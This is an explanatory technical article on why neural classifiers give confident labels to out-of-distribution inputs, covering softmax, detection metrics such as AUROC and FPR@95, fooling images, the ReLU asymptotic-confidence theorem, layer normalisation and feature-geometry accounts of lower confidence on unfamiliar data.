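# Overgeneralisation in neural classifiers: why networks give confident labels to inputs unlike their training data, and whether denoising autoencoders help

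## What is overgeneralisation, and how is it measured?

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as images or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It overgeneralises when it gives a confident label to an input that belongs to none of those classes or is unlike anything in its training data. This confidence is harmful because it can keep people from checking the label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical model that returns a confident diagnosis for a difficult case instead of flagging it for a doctor.

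*Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (Spigler, 2017) illustrates the problem with a linear classifier trained on only two handwritten digits, 0 and 6. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. If each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, the cut-off is a flat boundary that divides the space in two. Every point on one side is labelled 0 and every point on the other is labelled 6, so even an image of neither digit gets one of these labels. In Spigler's example, the classifier labels a 9 as a 6 and a picture of noise as a 0.

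Better accuracy on 0s and 6s would not help, because nothing in the training data indicates where a 9 should go. A curved boundary would not help either, because it would move some images from one label to the other but still give every image a label. Spigler points out that pixels drawn at random have a negligible chance of forming a recognisable picture, yet the classifier labels every picture they could form.

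### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Suppose the two-digit classifier receives a 9 and produces logits of 1 for "0" and 4 for "6". The exponentials are 2.7 and 54.6, so the probability of "6" is 54.6 / 57.3, or about 0.95.

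Now suppose the logits are −9 and −6, as they might be if the image looked like neither digit. The probability of "6" is still 0.95. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the output unchanged, as Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C*, a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, so only the differences between logits matter. Evidence against all the classes at once therefore cancels out, and the exponential magnifies the differences that remain. A gap of 3 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.95, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence in predictions to the exponential's fast growth.

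The probabilities must also sum to one, so lowering the probability of "0" raises that of "6". For an input that is neither digit, the classifier can assign 0.5 to each, but that is also the right output for a smudged digit that might be either, so the output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The same constraint also causes problems in language systems built this year. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested "decision models", which take a question and a list of choices and return probabilities that sum to one. When no choice on the list was correct, two of the three models, Jev and Liquid d1, still answered every time, with a mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. An even split over a list of ten would have given each choice 0.10. The parallel with an image classifier is loose, because these models read their labels with each question instead of learning them in training.

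One might simply add a label for "none of these". With language models the results are mixed:

- In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a language-model classifier with an explicit "Out of scope" label put 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope queries there, and wrongly sent 96 of 4,500 ordinary queries to the same place.
- Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, told the models to abstain if no valid option remained, and penalised wrong picks. The models still chose an invalid option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time. GPT-5 did so on 11.6% of questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 20.7%.
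- Six models that answer questions about video did worse in *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026). Their confidence barely fell after the correct answer disappeared, and "None of the above" usually got a probability near zero.

Not knowing the mathematics explains only a little of Kim and Jung's result. Claude Sonnet 5 still picked an invalid option 19.4% of the time on questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run.

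### Calibration, adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes

Overgeneralisation is easy to mistake for poor calibration. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) calls a classifier well calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Researchers usually check this on data like the training data. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap is the expected calibration error.

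A classifier can pass that check and still overgeneralise badly. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Its calibration error on new digits was 0.21 percentage points, which is close to perfect. On handwritten letters, its average confidence was 82%, although almost all of its labels were wrong.

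An adversarial example is a real input changed so slightly that no person would notice, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. For example, a classifier might label an altered photograph of a lion as a library, even though the picture still shows a lion and "lion" is one of the available labels. In overgeneralisation, the classifier confidently labels an input that fits none of the available labels and may look nothing like the training data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) draw this contrast in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* to introduce their experiments, described below.

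Classifiers also make ordinary mistakes, such as labelling a badly written 4 as a 9, and these can be confident too. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier got 1.69% of its test images wrong, with an average confidence of 86% on those images. But more or better training on the same ten classes can fix such mistakes, since the correct label exists and the training data contain examples of it. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treat detecting errors and detecting foreign inputs as separate problems, though they try the same confidence score on both.

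### Two ways to test for it

Most classifiers rely on the assumption that test inputs come from the same source as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. Two research tasks remove this assumption.

In open-set recognition, the experimenter trains a classifier on K of a dataset's N classes and tests it on all N. The classifier has to label inputs from the K known classes correctly and reject the rest. In Spigler's example, K = 2 and N = 10, if the test includes every digit.

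Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection requires the same two abilities, but the foreign inputs can come from a wider range of sources, often a different dataset or noise. An input from the same source as the training data is called in-distribution. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a 9 resembles a 6. Far-OOD inputs, such as a photograph of a shirt given to a digit classifier, are clearly different. Salehi and colleagues note that researchers use the names of these fields interchangeably, and the same scores and measures can be used in each.

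### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues generated their inputs with an evolutionary algorithm, whereas both tasks above use collected inputs. The algorithm starts from random images and keeps, for each class, the image with the highest confidence so far. At each step it randomly alters a copy of a stored image, and the copy replaces any stored image whose score it beats. In one version each pixel mutates independently, which produces static. In the other, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns with stripes and symmetries.

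Both versions succeeded almost immediately against a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%. In fewer than 50 generations, the static version produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

The team then moved to AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Here static mostly failed. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images above 99%. Patterns did far better, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contain fragments of the class, such as the orange of a starfish on the blue of water, or red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. They explain that an evolved image needs only the features that separate its class from the others, so a starfish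 image can score highly without showing arms. A third method, which follows the gradient of a class's probability with respect to the pixels, also reached 99.99% confidence.

They also tried adding an extra class for fooling images. This failed on digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, with the extra class making up a quarter of the training set, evolution still found new images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of that drop came from the network recognising the generator's style, since it also put 45 of 70 *recognisable* pictures made by the same technique into the fooling class. Spigler objects more generally to such "negative" training examples, because the possible negatives are practically endless and nobody can list in advance all the categories a classifier will meet.

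Fooling images come from a search that deliberately raises the network's confidence. They show that the network can be confident in regions with no training data, but other measures are needed to estimate how often an unfamiliar input falls into such a region by accident.

### Measures of confidence and detection

The simplest measure is mean maximum confidence, the average over a set of inputs of the largest class probability. With ten classes it cannot fall below 10%. A common test is to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then show it the house numbers in the SVHN dataset. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured a mean of 80.0% on this test in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Tang and colleagues (2026) measured 84% on a network with no special defence. The same network averaged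 98% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 87% on random noise.

A classifier's confidence can help tell foreign inputs from familiar ones even when its average confidence on the foreign inputs is high, as long as it is usually higher on the familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise, but it was usually more confident on real digits. Ullah and Khojasteh report a CIFAR-10 classifier whose median confidence on familiar images exceeds 0.99999, so a foreign image with a confidence of 0.99 would rank below at least half of the familiar ones.

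AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ranking. Let s be any score meant to be high for strange inputs, for instance one minus the confidence. Then, ignoring ties,

AUROC = P( s(random OOD input) > s(random in-distribution input) )

A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On the Gaussian noise just mentioned, Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier reached 0.90.

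Using a detector requires choosing a threshold. The usual choice accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and the share of OOD inputs that also get through is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar", so lower is better. FPR@95 can be high even when mean confidence is much lower on OOD inputs. Tang and colleagues tested a plain ImageNet network on five OOD image collections. Its mean confidence fell from 80% on ImageNet to between 36% and 48% on the others, but its FPR@95 was between 53% and 72%. The network also gives low confidence to many ImageNet photographs, so accepting 95% of them requires a threshold low enough that most of the OOD images pass too.

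The hardest current test of this kind uses mislabelled images from ImageNet itself. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with validation images that a recent relabelling effort could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept the 655 that clearly show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original dataset labels an electric ray. They paired eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels with 21 detection methods, and the best pair wrongly accepted 64.4% of these images at the standard threshold. Models that match images to text did somewhat better when also given a long list of wrong answers to compare against, but no practical combination got below 51%.

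These are extreme near-OOD images, since each of them once got past human annotators. How badly a modern classifier overgeneralises depends heavily on the test images, and the problem can almost vanish with easier ones. With its best detector, EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, let through only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, but between 5.8% and 48.2% of each of ten other established collections.

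Rozumnyi and colleagues' results also show why papers report both detection measures. EVA02-L's best AUROC was nearly the same on the new images (0.842) as on the hardest older collection (0.833), but the corresponding false positive rates were 65.0% and 48.2%. The two measures can differ like this because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

### Fooling rate and thresholded accuracy

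A separate measure, the fooling rate, applies to inputs built by optimisation. It is the share of attempts in which the search finds an input that the classifier labels with confidence above some threshold. In Spigler's version, a small generator network produces the images, and the search adjusts the generator's weights to raise the probability of a chosen digit. The search makes 20 attempts for each of the ten digits, with up to 10,000 adjustments per attempt. With the threshold at 90%, it fooled an ordinary convolutional network in all 200 attempts, after 63.5 adjustments on average.

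A fooling rate of zero means that this search, with this budget, found no fooling inputs. It can also mean that the classifier is useless. For example, multiplying all of the same network's probabilities by 0.89 changes no labels, so ordinary accuracy stays the same. The fooling rate drops from 100% to zero because no input can now reach 90% confidence. But genuine digits can't reach 90% either, so a user who acts only on predictions above that threshold would never act.

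Spigler therefore reports thresholded accuracy alongside the fooling rate. This measure counts a test image as correct only if the label is right and the confidence exceeds the threshold used in the fooling test. The ordinary network scores 99.35% on MNIST without a threshold and 99.23% with a 90% threshold. The version scaled by 0.89 would score 99.35% without the threshold and 0% with it. The check matters for Spigler's own method because that method also multiplies the classifier's probabilities by a number between 0 and 1, which a denoising autoencoder computes separately for each input.

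## Does the geometry of a ReLU network force it to be confident far from its data?

The linear classifier for 0s and 6s becomes more confident as an image moves away from the decision boundary, because the gap between its two logits is proportional to the distance from that boundary. A picture far out on the "6" side therefore gets the label "6" with near certainty, whatever it shows. Deep networks have much more complicated boundaries, but one very common type, the ReLU network, behaves like a linear classifier once the input is far enough out. Hein and colleagues proved that in almost every direction, the network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves farther out.

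The proof is short, and its assumptions matter for deciding how much of the overconfidence in real image classifiers it can explain.

### A function made of linear pieces

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

Now fix which units are on. The first layer's outputs are then a linear function of the input plus some constants, with zeros in place of the units that are off. The second layer multiplies these by weights and adds more constants, which gives another linear function plus constants, and so on up to the logits. For each on/off pattern, the whole network reduces to

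f(x) = Vx + c

where x is the input, V is a matrix with one row per class, and c holds one constant per class.

The inputs that share a pattern form a region. Each first-layer unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, so its state shows which side of that boundary the input is on. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the totals in the second layer are also linear in the input, so those units switch at flat boundaries too. A region is therefore the set of points that lie on a particular side of each boundary, with one boundary per hidden unit. Any such set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

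The same is true of networks with convolutional layers, residual connections, pooling or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero.

For example, a tiny network might have one input x, one hidden unit h = max(0, x − 2), and two logits, 0.5h and 0. For x below 2, the unit is off, both logits are zero and the confidence is 0.5. For x above 2, the gap between the logits is 0.5x − 1. The network therefore has two regions, with one linear formula in each.

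Multiplying any input x by a growing number a moves the point ax along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it can't come back. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, a single V and a single c determine all the logits.

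### Why the confidence tends to 1

Hein and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 requires only that V have no two identical rows in any region. Under that condition, for almost every input x there is a class k whose softmax probability at ax tends to 1 as a grows.

To prove it, look at the last region on the ray. If v_i is the row of V for class i, the logit of class i at ax is

f_i(ax) = a(v_i · x) + c_i

Let k be the class with the largest v_i · x. Its lead over any other class j is

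f_k(ax) − f_j(ax) = a(v_k − v_j) · x + (c_k − c_j)

The first term grows without limit as a increases and the second stays fixed, so the lead grows without limit too. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−(f_k − f_j)))

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so p_k tends to 1.

Only a tie for the largest v_i · x could prevent this. Two different rows v_j and v_k tie only where (v_k − v_j) · x = 0, which is a flat slice through the input space with no volume. Because there are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, there are finitely many such slices, and a randomly chosen x has zero probability of landing on one, which is what "almost every" means here.

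In the tiny network, scaling the input x = 1 by a gives a gap of 0.5a − 1 once a passes 2. The confidence is 0.5 at a = 2, 0.982 at a = 10 and 0.9999 at a = 20.

If the input instead starts at x = −1 and moves further in the negative direction, the hidden unit stays off. Both rows of V are zero in that region, and the confidence stays at 0.5 however far the input goes. The theorem's condition excludes this case. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless the output is constant anyway, but they don't measure how often it happens. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines a related condition, that V contains no zeros, in a small network trained on synthetic data. About 6.3% of the plotted points violated it, all in one outer region.

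The proof doesn't use the training data, so the theorem also holds for a network with random weights, as long as no region has identical rows. The theorem applies to points far from the data only because any finite training set lies within some distance of the origin, so a point scaled far enough must be far from all of it. More data or better labels may change how fast the confidence rises along a ray, but they don't change its limit.

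### A classifier whose confidence fades with distance

The softmax isn't enough to cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each training point adds a bump of height α_kl to the logit, and γ sets how quickly the bump fades. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

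Theorem 3.2 gives a distance at which this is guaranteed. For each pair of classes, add up the differences between their bump heights, ignoring signs, and let B be the largest total. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training point. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log( B / log(1 + Kε) )

then every class probability is within ε of 1/K.

In the proof, any two logits at distance r differ by at most B exp(−γr²), which the condition keeps at or below log(1 + Kε). The probability of class k is one divided by the sum of exp(f_j − f_k) over all K classes j, and each term in that sum lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K, which is 1/K + ε, and a similar calculation gives the lower limit.

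Suppose there are two classes, one training point, and a logit gap of 5exp(−r²). The confidence is 0.993 at the training point, 0.863 at r = 1 and 0.523 at r = 2. With γ = 1, B = 5 and ε = 0.05, the theorem gives a guaranteed distance of 1.99, which is only slightly larger than necessary.

An RBF network has low confidence far from its training data because its logits depend on the distance to the training points, which a ReLU network doesn't compute. Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem. Later papers achieved this by modifying the ReLU classifier, starting with *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019).

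### Why adjusting the output doesn't help

A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 10, the tiny network's confidence at a = 20 falls from 0.9999 to 0.71, but at a = 200 it is 0.99995. Any fixed temperature only increases the distance at which the network becomes overconfident, and it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

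Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't solve the problem. Every training input has finite logits, so its confidence is below 1, and a point far enough along almost any ray gets a higher confidence than all of them. Any threshold that accepts every training input therefore accepts that point too. An ordinary "none of these" class doesn't solve the problem either, because it adds one more row to V, and nothing guarantees that this row gives the largest logit far from the data in every direction.

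Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument to other measures of uncertainty. One is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly. Others measure disagreement between several networks, or between several runs of one network with different units randomly switched off. Under conditions like those above, each measure approaches a fixed value as an input feature grows, so it eventually stops changing with distance from the training data.

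This result is weaker than the one for a single network, because the fixed value need not indicate certainty. If two networks are each certain of a different class, their averaged prediction is 0.5 for both classes, which a detector would flag. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on synthetic data, an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had fewer large areas of constant certainty than the other methods.

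Bayesian neural networks, which average over plausible values of the weights, have a similar limit. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) explain that the variance of such a network's output grows with the square of the distance from the training data. Its standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to the distance, as the logits do, so the uncertainty never outgrows the evidence for the winning class. They fix this by adding infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance, fast enough for the uncertainty to outgrow the evidence.

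### Smooth activations

Many current networks don't use ReLU. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, often use smooth substitutes such as GELU and SiLU (also called Swish). Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU.

Hein and colleagues' theorem extends to networks that use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions that stay close to ReLU. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17. SiLU differs by at most about 0.28, since its minimum is −0.278, as *nGPT* (2024) notes, and it departs from ReLU by the same amount on the positive side. If a ReLU network meets the theorem's condition and every ReLU is replaced with one of these functions, keeping the weights, each replacement changes a unit's output by a bounded amount, and the later layers can magnify that change only by a fixed factor. The logits therefore stay within a constant of the original ones, however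 far out the input goes. The top logit's lead over the others still grows without limit, so the confidence still tends to 1.

Measurements on small networks fit this. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce x² for inputs between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but the trained network had units facing both ways, so it grew linearly in both directions, with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. Fourteen of 15 such networks did the same. The exception was a poorly fitted network whose units all faced the same way.

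Sigmoid units behave differently from ReLUs because their outputs are bounded. The output of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other, although the target was 9 at both edges. A sigmoid classifier's confidence would also level off below 1, but this gives little protection because a logit gap that levels off at 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

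### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation has a bigger effect. It subtracts the mean of a layer's d activations from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Before any learned rescaling, the result always has length √d, as *Traveling Words* (2023) describes geometrically. Multiplying all the activations by 100 beforehand doesn't change the result.

The proof fails for networks in which every path to the logits passes through a layer normalisation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can tend to 1 only if one logit's lead over all the others grows without limit. Layer normalisation prevents this by keeping the logits bounded. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, doesn't bound them, because at test time it rescales activations using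 averages stored during training, which is a linear step.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded over all inputs. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In their experiments with ordinary networks of two 128-unit layers, the plain network's output continued in a straight line outside the training range, while the normalised networks' outputs soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, since Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weights fit the training data equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

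A bounded logit can still be large. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) bounds every logit by the overall size of the weight matrix times the length of the vector it multiplies. In a classifier with 1,024 normalised features, the feature vector has length 32. If the weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 32, while a confidence of 0.9999 needs a gap of only 9.2. The limit also rises with the number of features. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) shows that a softmax applied directly after layer normalisation puts all its probability on one class as the number of features goes to infinity, unless there is a tie.

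Layer normalisation stops confidence from rising towards 1 with distance, but it doesn't make the confidence low. Some evidence suggests that it also restrains confidence more generally. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the language model GPT-2 Medium made more confident predictions after layer normalisation was removed, with their average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. But that experiment didn't involve inputs far from the training data.

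The theorem has little bearing on the inputs to language models, because these are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be multiplied by a number such as 20.

### How far is far enough?

The theorem describes a limit, so the confidence might become high at twice the normal brightness or only at a million times it. Hein and colleagues measured how much inputs had to be scaled for normally trained networks. They started from images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest scaling factor, at least 1, that raised the confidence to 99.9%, repeating this 10,000 times for each network. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the valid maximum, so the researchers also clipped the values back into range and counted how many images still got more than 95% confidence. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

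| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The factors are surprisingly small. Even networks that Hein and colleagues trained to give low confidence on noise eventually reached 99.9% confidence, though most needed a larger factor.

The argument about regions works for a ray from any starting point, not only the origin, and Rashid and colleagues tested both kinds. They took noise images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and either multiplied them by 10,000 or added a step of length 10,000 in a random direction. For normally trained networks on five datasets, the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, accepted between 99.4% and 100% of these inputs.

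The limit can set in early partly because the outputs of trained networks quickly become nearly linear along a ray, even though the ray could in principle cross a huge number of regions before reaching its last one. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to the outputs of ReLU networks along rays outside the training range, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. They also proved that, for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, the difference between the slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray.

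A logit gap that grows in a straight line must still become large before the prediction is confident. With two classes, 99.9% confidence requires a gap of 6.9, and how soon a network reaches it depends on the slope. The tiny network, with a slope of 0.5, reaches it at a scale of about 16.

### What this leaves unexplained about images

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. An image whose brightest pixel is at half the maximum can at most double in brightness. A typical MNIST digit has nearly white strokes, so it can hardly be brightened. The theorem fits data without natural limits much better, such as sensor readings or hospital records. Ulmer and Cinà show that it can be enough for a single feature to grow, for instance if someone enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms.

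The clipped images in the table are valid pictures, and the networks were very confident about them, but this doesn't follow from the theorem because clipping takes the image off the ray. Clipping also produces unusual pictures. At a factor of 28.1, about 96% of the values in a uniform noise image exceed the maximum, so the clipped image is almost entirely white. At 1.5, a third of the pixels turn white. Like fooling images, these results show that regions of high confidence exist within the valid range, but not that an unfamiliar image is likely to fall into one. On blurred noise images that were already within the valid range, the same networks had average confidences of 46% (MNIST), 61% (CIFAR-100), 72% (SVHN) and 83% (CIFAR-10). The last two are bad, but none is close to the 99.9% that scaling produces.

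An input can also be unfamiliar without being far from the origin. A 9 shown to the classifier for 0s and 6s is no brighter or larger than the digits it was trained on, and neither is a handwritten letter. A photograph of a shirt has to fit within the same range of pixel values. Such images may lie in regions that contain training data, or in regions that the training images closely shaped, and the network's behaviour at infinity along a ray doesn't constrain its confidence there. Real OOD images often get lower confidence than familiar ones, which the theorem neither predicts nor rules out.

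## Why do trained networks often lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and when do they not?

A network trained on CIFAR-10 is usually very confident about SVHN's house numbers, but its confidence still separates the two datasets fairly well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) lists four published tests of this pair, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.93 for plain softmax confidence. Across other datasets and architectures, it reports a range of 0.75 to 0.99. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically raise the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

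Trained networks are often less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, which the scaling theorem would not lead one to expect. If confidence simply rose with distance from the training data, the reverse would be true and the AUROC would be below 0.5. Pearce and colleagues argue that training produces, as a by-product, a rough mechanism for becoming less certain on unfamiliar inputs, though many researchers had written that ordinary networks have none. The mechanism depends on how the last layer arranges the classes and on how weakly the deeper layers respond to images without the patterns they were trained to find.

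### How the last layer arranges the classes

The last layer computes the logit of class i as w_i · z, where z is the feature vector and w_i is the weight vector for that class. (If one feature is always 1, its weight serves as the bias.) The logit is large when z is long and points in roughly the same direction as w_i.

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Pearce and colleagues work out which arrangement of features and weights minimises this loss plus a penalty on large weights. They assume that the classes are equally common, each class forms a Gaussian cluster of features, the cluster centres are equally far from the origin, and there are at least K − 1 features for K classes. Under those assumptions, each class should form a tight cluster along its own weight vector, and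 the weight vectors should have equal lengths and spread out as evenly as possible.

The angle between them follows from the symmetry. Evenly spread vectors of length 1 sum to zero, so the dot product of that sum with itself is also zero:

K + K(K − 1) cos θ = 0, and therefore cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

With three classes the directions are 120° apart, and with ten they are about 96° apart. The weights of trained networks, from small digit classifiers to an ImageNet network, come reasonably close to this. The main difference is that when there are many classes, related ones such as dog breeds lie closer together.

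An even spread helps detection because it leaves wide gaps between the classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects an unfamiliar one only if the unfamiliar image's features land closer to a boundary between classes than those of 95% of the training images. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues froze the last layer of a small network in several arrangements and trained the other layers on three MNIST digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only the evenly spread version and the one with a freely trained last layer were good at detecting images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

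It is less clear that tight clusters help OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards one point, makes it worse. This is consistent with the calculation, which finds the best arrangement for the training loss. But a network that clusters each class more tightly may also discard details that would have distinguished an unfamiliar image.

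### Why unfamiliar images get weak responses

A toy classifier with two-dimensional inputs can learn the same even arrangement and still be confident far from its data. The other half of the explanation is which features an unfamiliar image produces.

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image or an earlier layer's output. It responds most strongly where the patch beneath it matches the pattern in its weights. Training adapts the later filters to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, so its feature values are small, and the patterns it does contain tend to appear in unusual combinations.

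Writing each dot product as two lengths and the cosine of an angle shows what this does to confidence:

p_i = exp(‖w_i‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_i) / Σ_j exp(‖w_j‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_j)

Here θ_i is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class i. The feature length ‖z‖ multiplies every logit, so halving it has the same effect as doubling the softmax temperature, and confidence falls. Turning the features away from the nearest class direction also lowers confidence if the class directions are evenly spread. Pearce and colleagues prove this for two and three classes, and approximately for very many. If the directions are unevenly spread, turning the features away can raise confidence. In their counterexample, the largest cosine drops from 1 to 0.9 and confidence rises from 0.665 to 0.700.

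Suppose a network has ten evenly spread class weight vectors of length 1, and a familiar image's features have length 10 and point exactly along its class's vector. The network's confidence is then 0.9999. Halving either the feature length or the cosine of the angle between the features and that vector lowers the confidence to 0.966, and halving both lowers it to 0.64, provided the other nine classes' scores stay equal to each other.

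Pearce and colleagues also tested the idea on a large sample of possible inputs. They shrank MNIST digits to 9×9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. Then they fed it about 100 million random black-and-white 9×9 images and kept the five it classified most confidently as each digit. These images were noisy, but all had features reminiscent of the digit the network assigned them.

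This is decent evidence about which random images rank highest, but it doesn't show that confidence in them was low. The sample covers only about one in 18 quadrillion of the 2^81 possible images, and a deliberate search can find much worse cases, as the fooling images showed.

Depth seems to strengthen the effect. When Pearce and colleagues trained networks of different depths on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and tested them on the other, accuracy soon levelled off, but AUROC improved significantly in the deeper networks. Feature vectors also shrink in networks trained without class labels. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) trained two such networks on CIFAR-10. Their feature vectors were slightly shorter on new CIFAR-10 photographs than on the training images, and much shorter on CIFAR-100. Training on CIFAR-100 reversed the pattern.

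### Where the lost AUROC goes

Softmax confidence still falls well short of perfect detection. Pearce and colleagues divide the shortfall between three causes:

- **Saturation.** The confidence is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 for many familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so nothing ranks them.
- **Extrapolation.** The features lie far from every training cluster, but in a region where the softmax is confident.
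- **Feature overlap.** An unfamiliar input and a training input produce nearly the same features, so nothing computed from the features can separate them.

To measure the effects of saturation, extrapolation and overlap, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They scored each input by the entropy of its class probabilities. Dividing the logits by 10 before computing the probabilities removes any saturation, and the gain in AUROC shows how much saturation had lowered it. They then replaced the softmax score with a density model, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features, which can flag a feature vector far from the training clusters even if the logits are confident. The further gain shows how much extrapolation had lowered the AUROC. They attribute the remaining gap between the AUROC and 100% to overlap.

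| Training data | Softmax AUROC (%) | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

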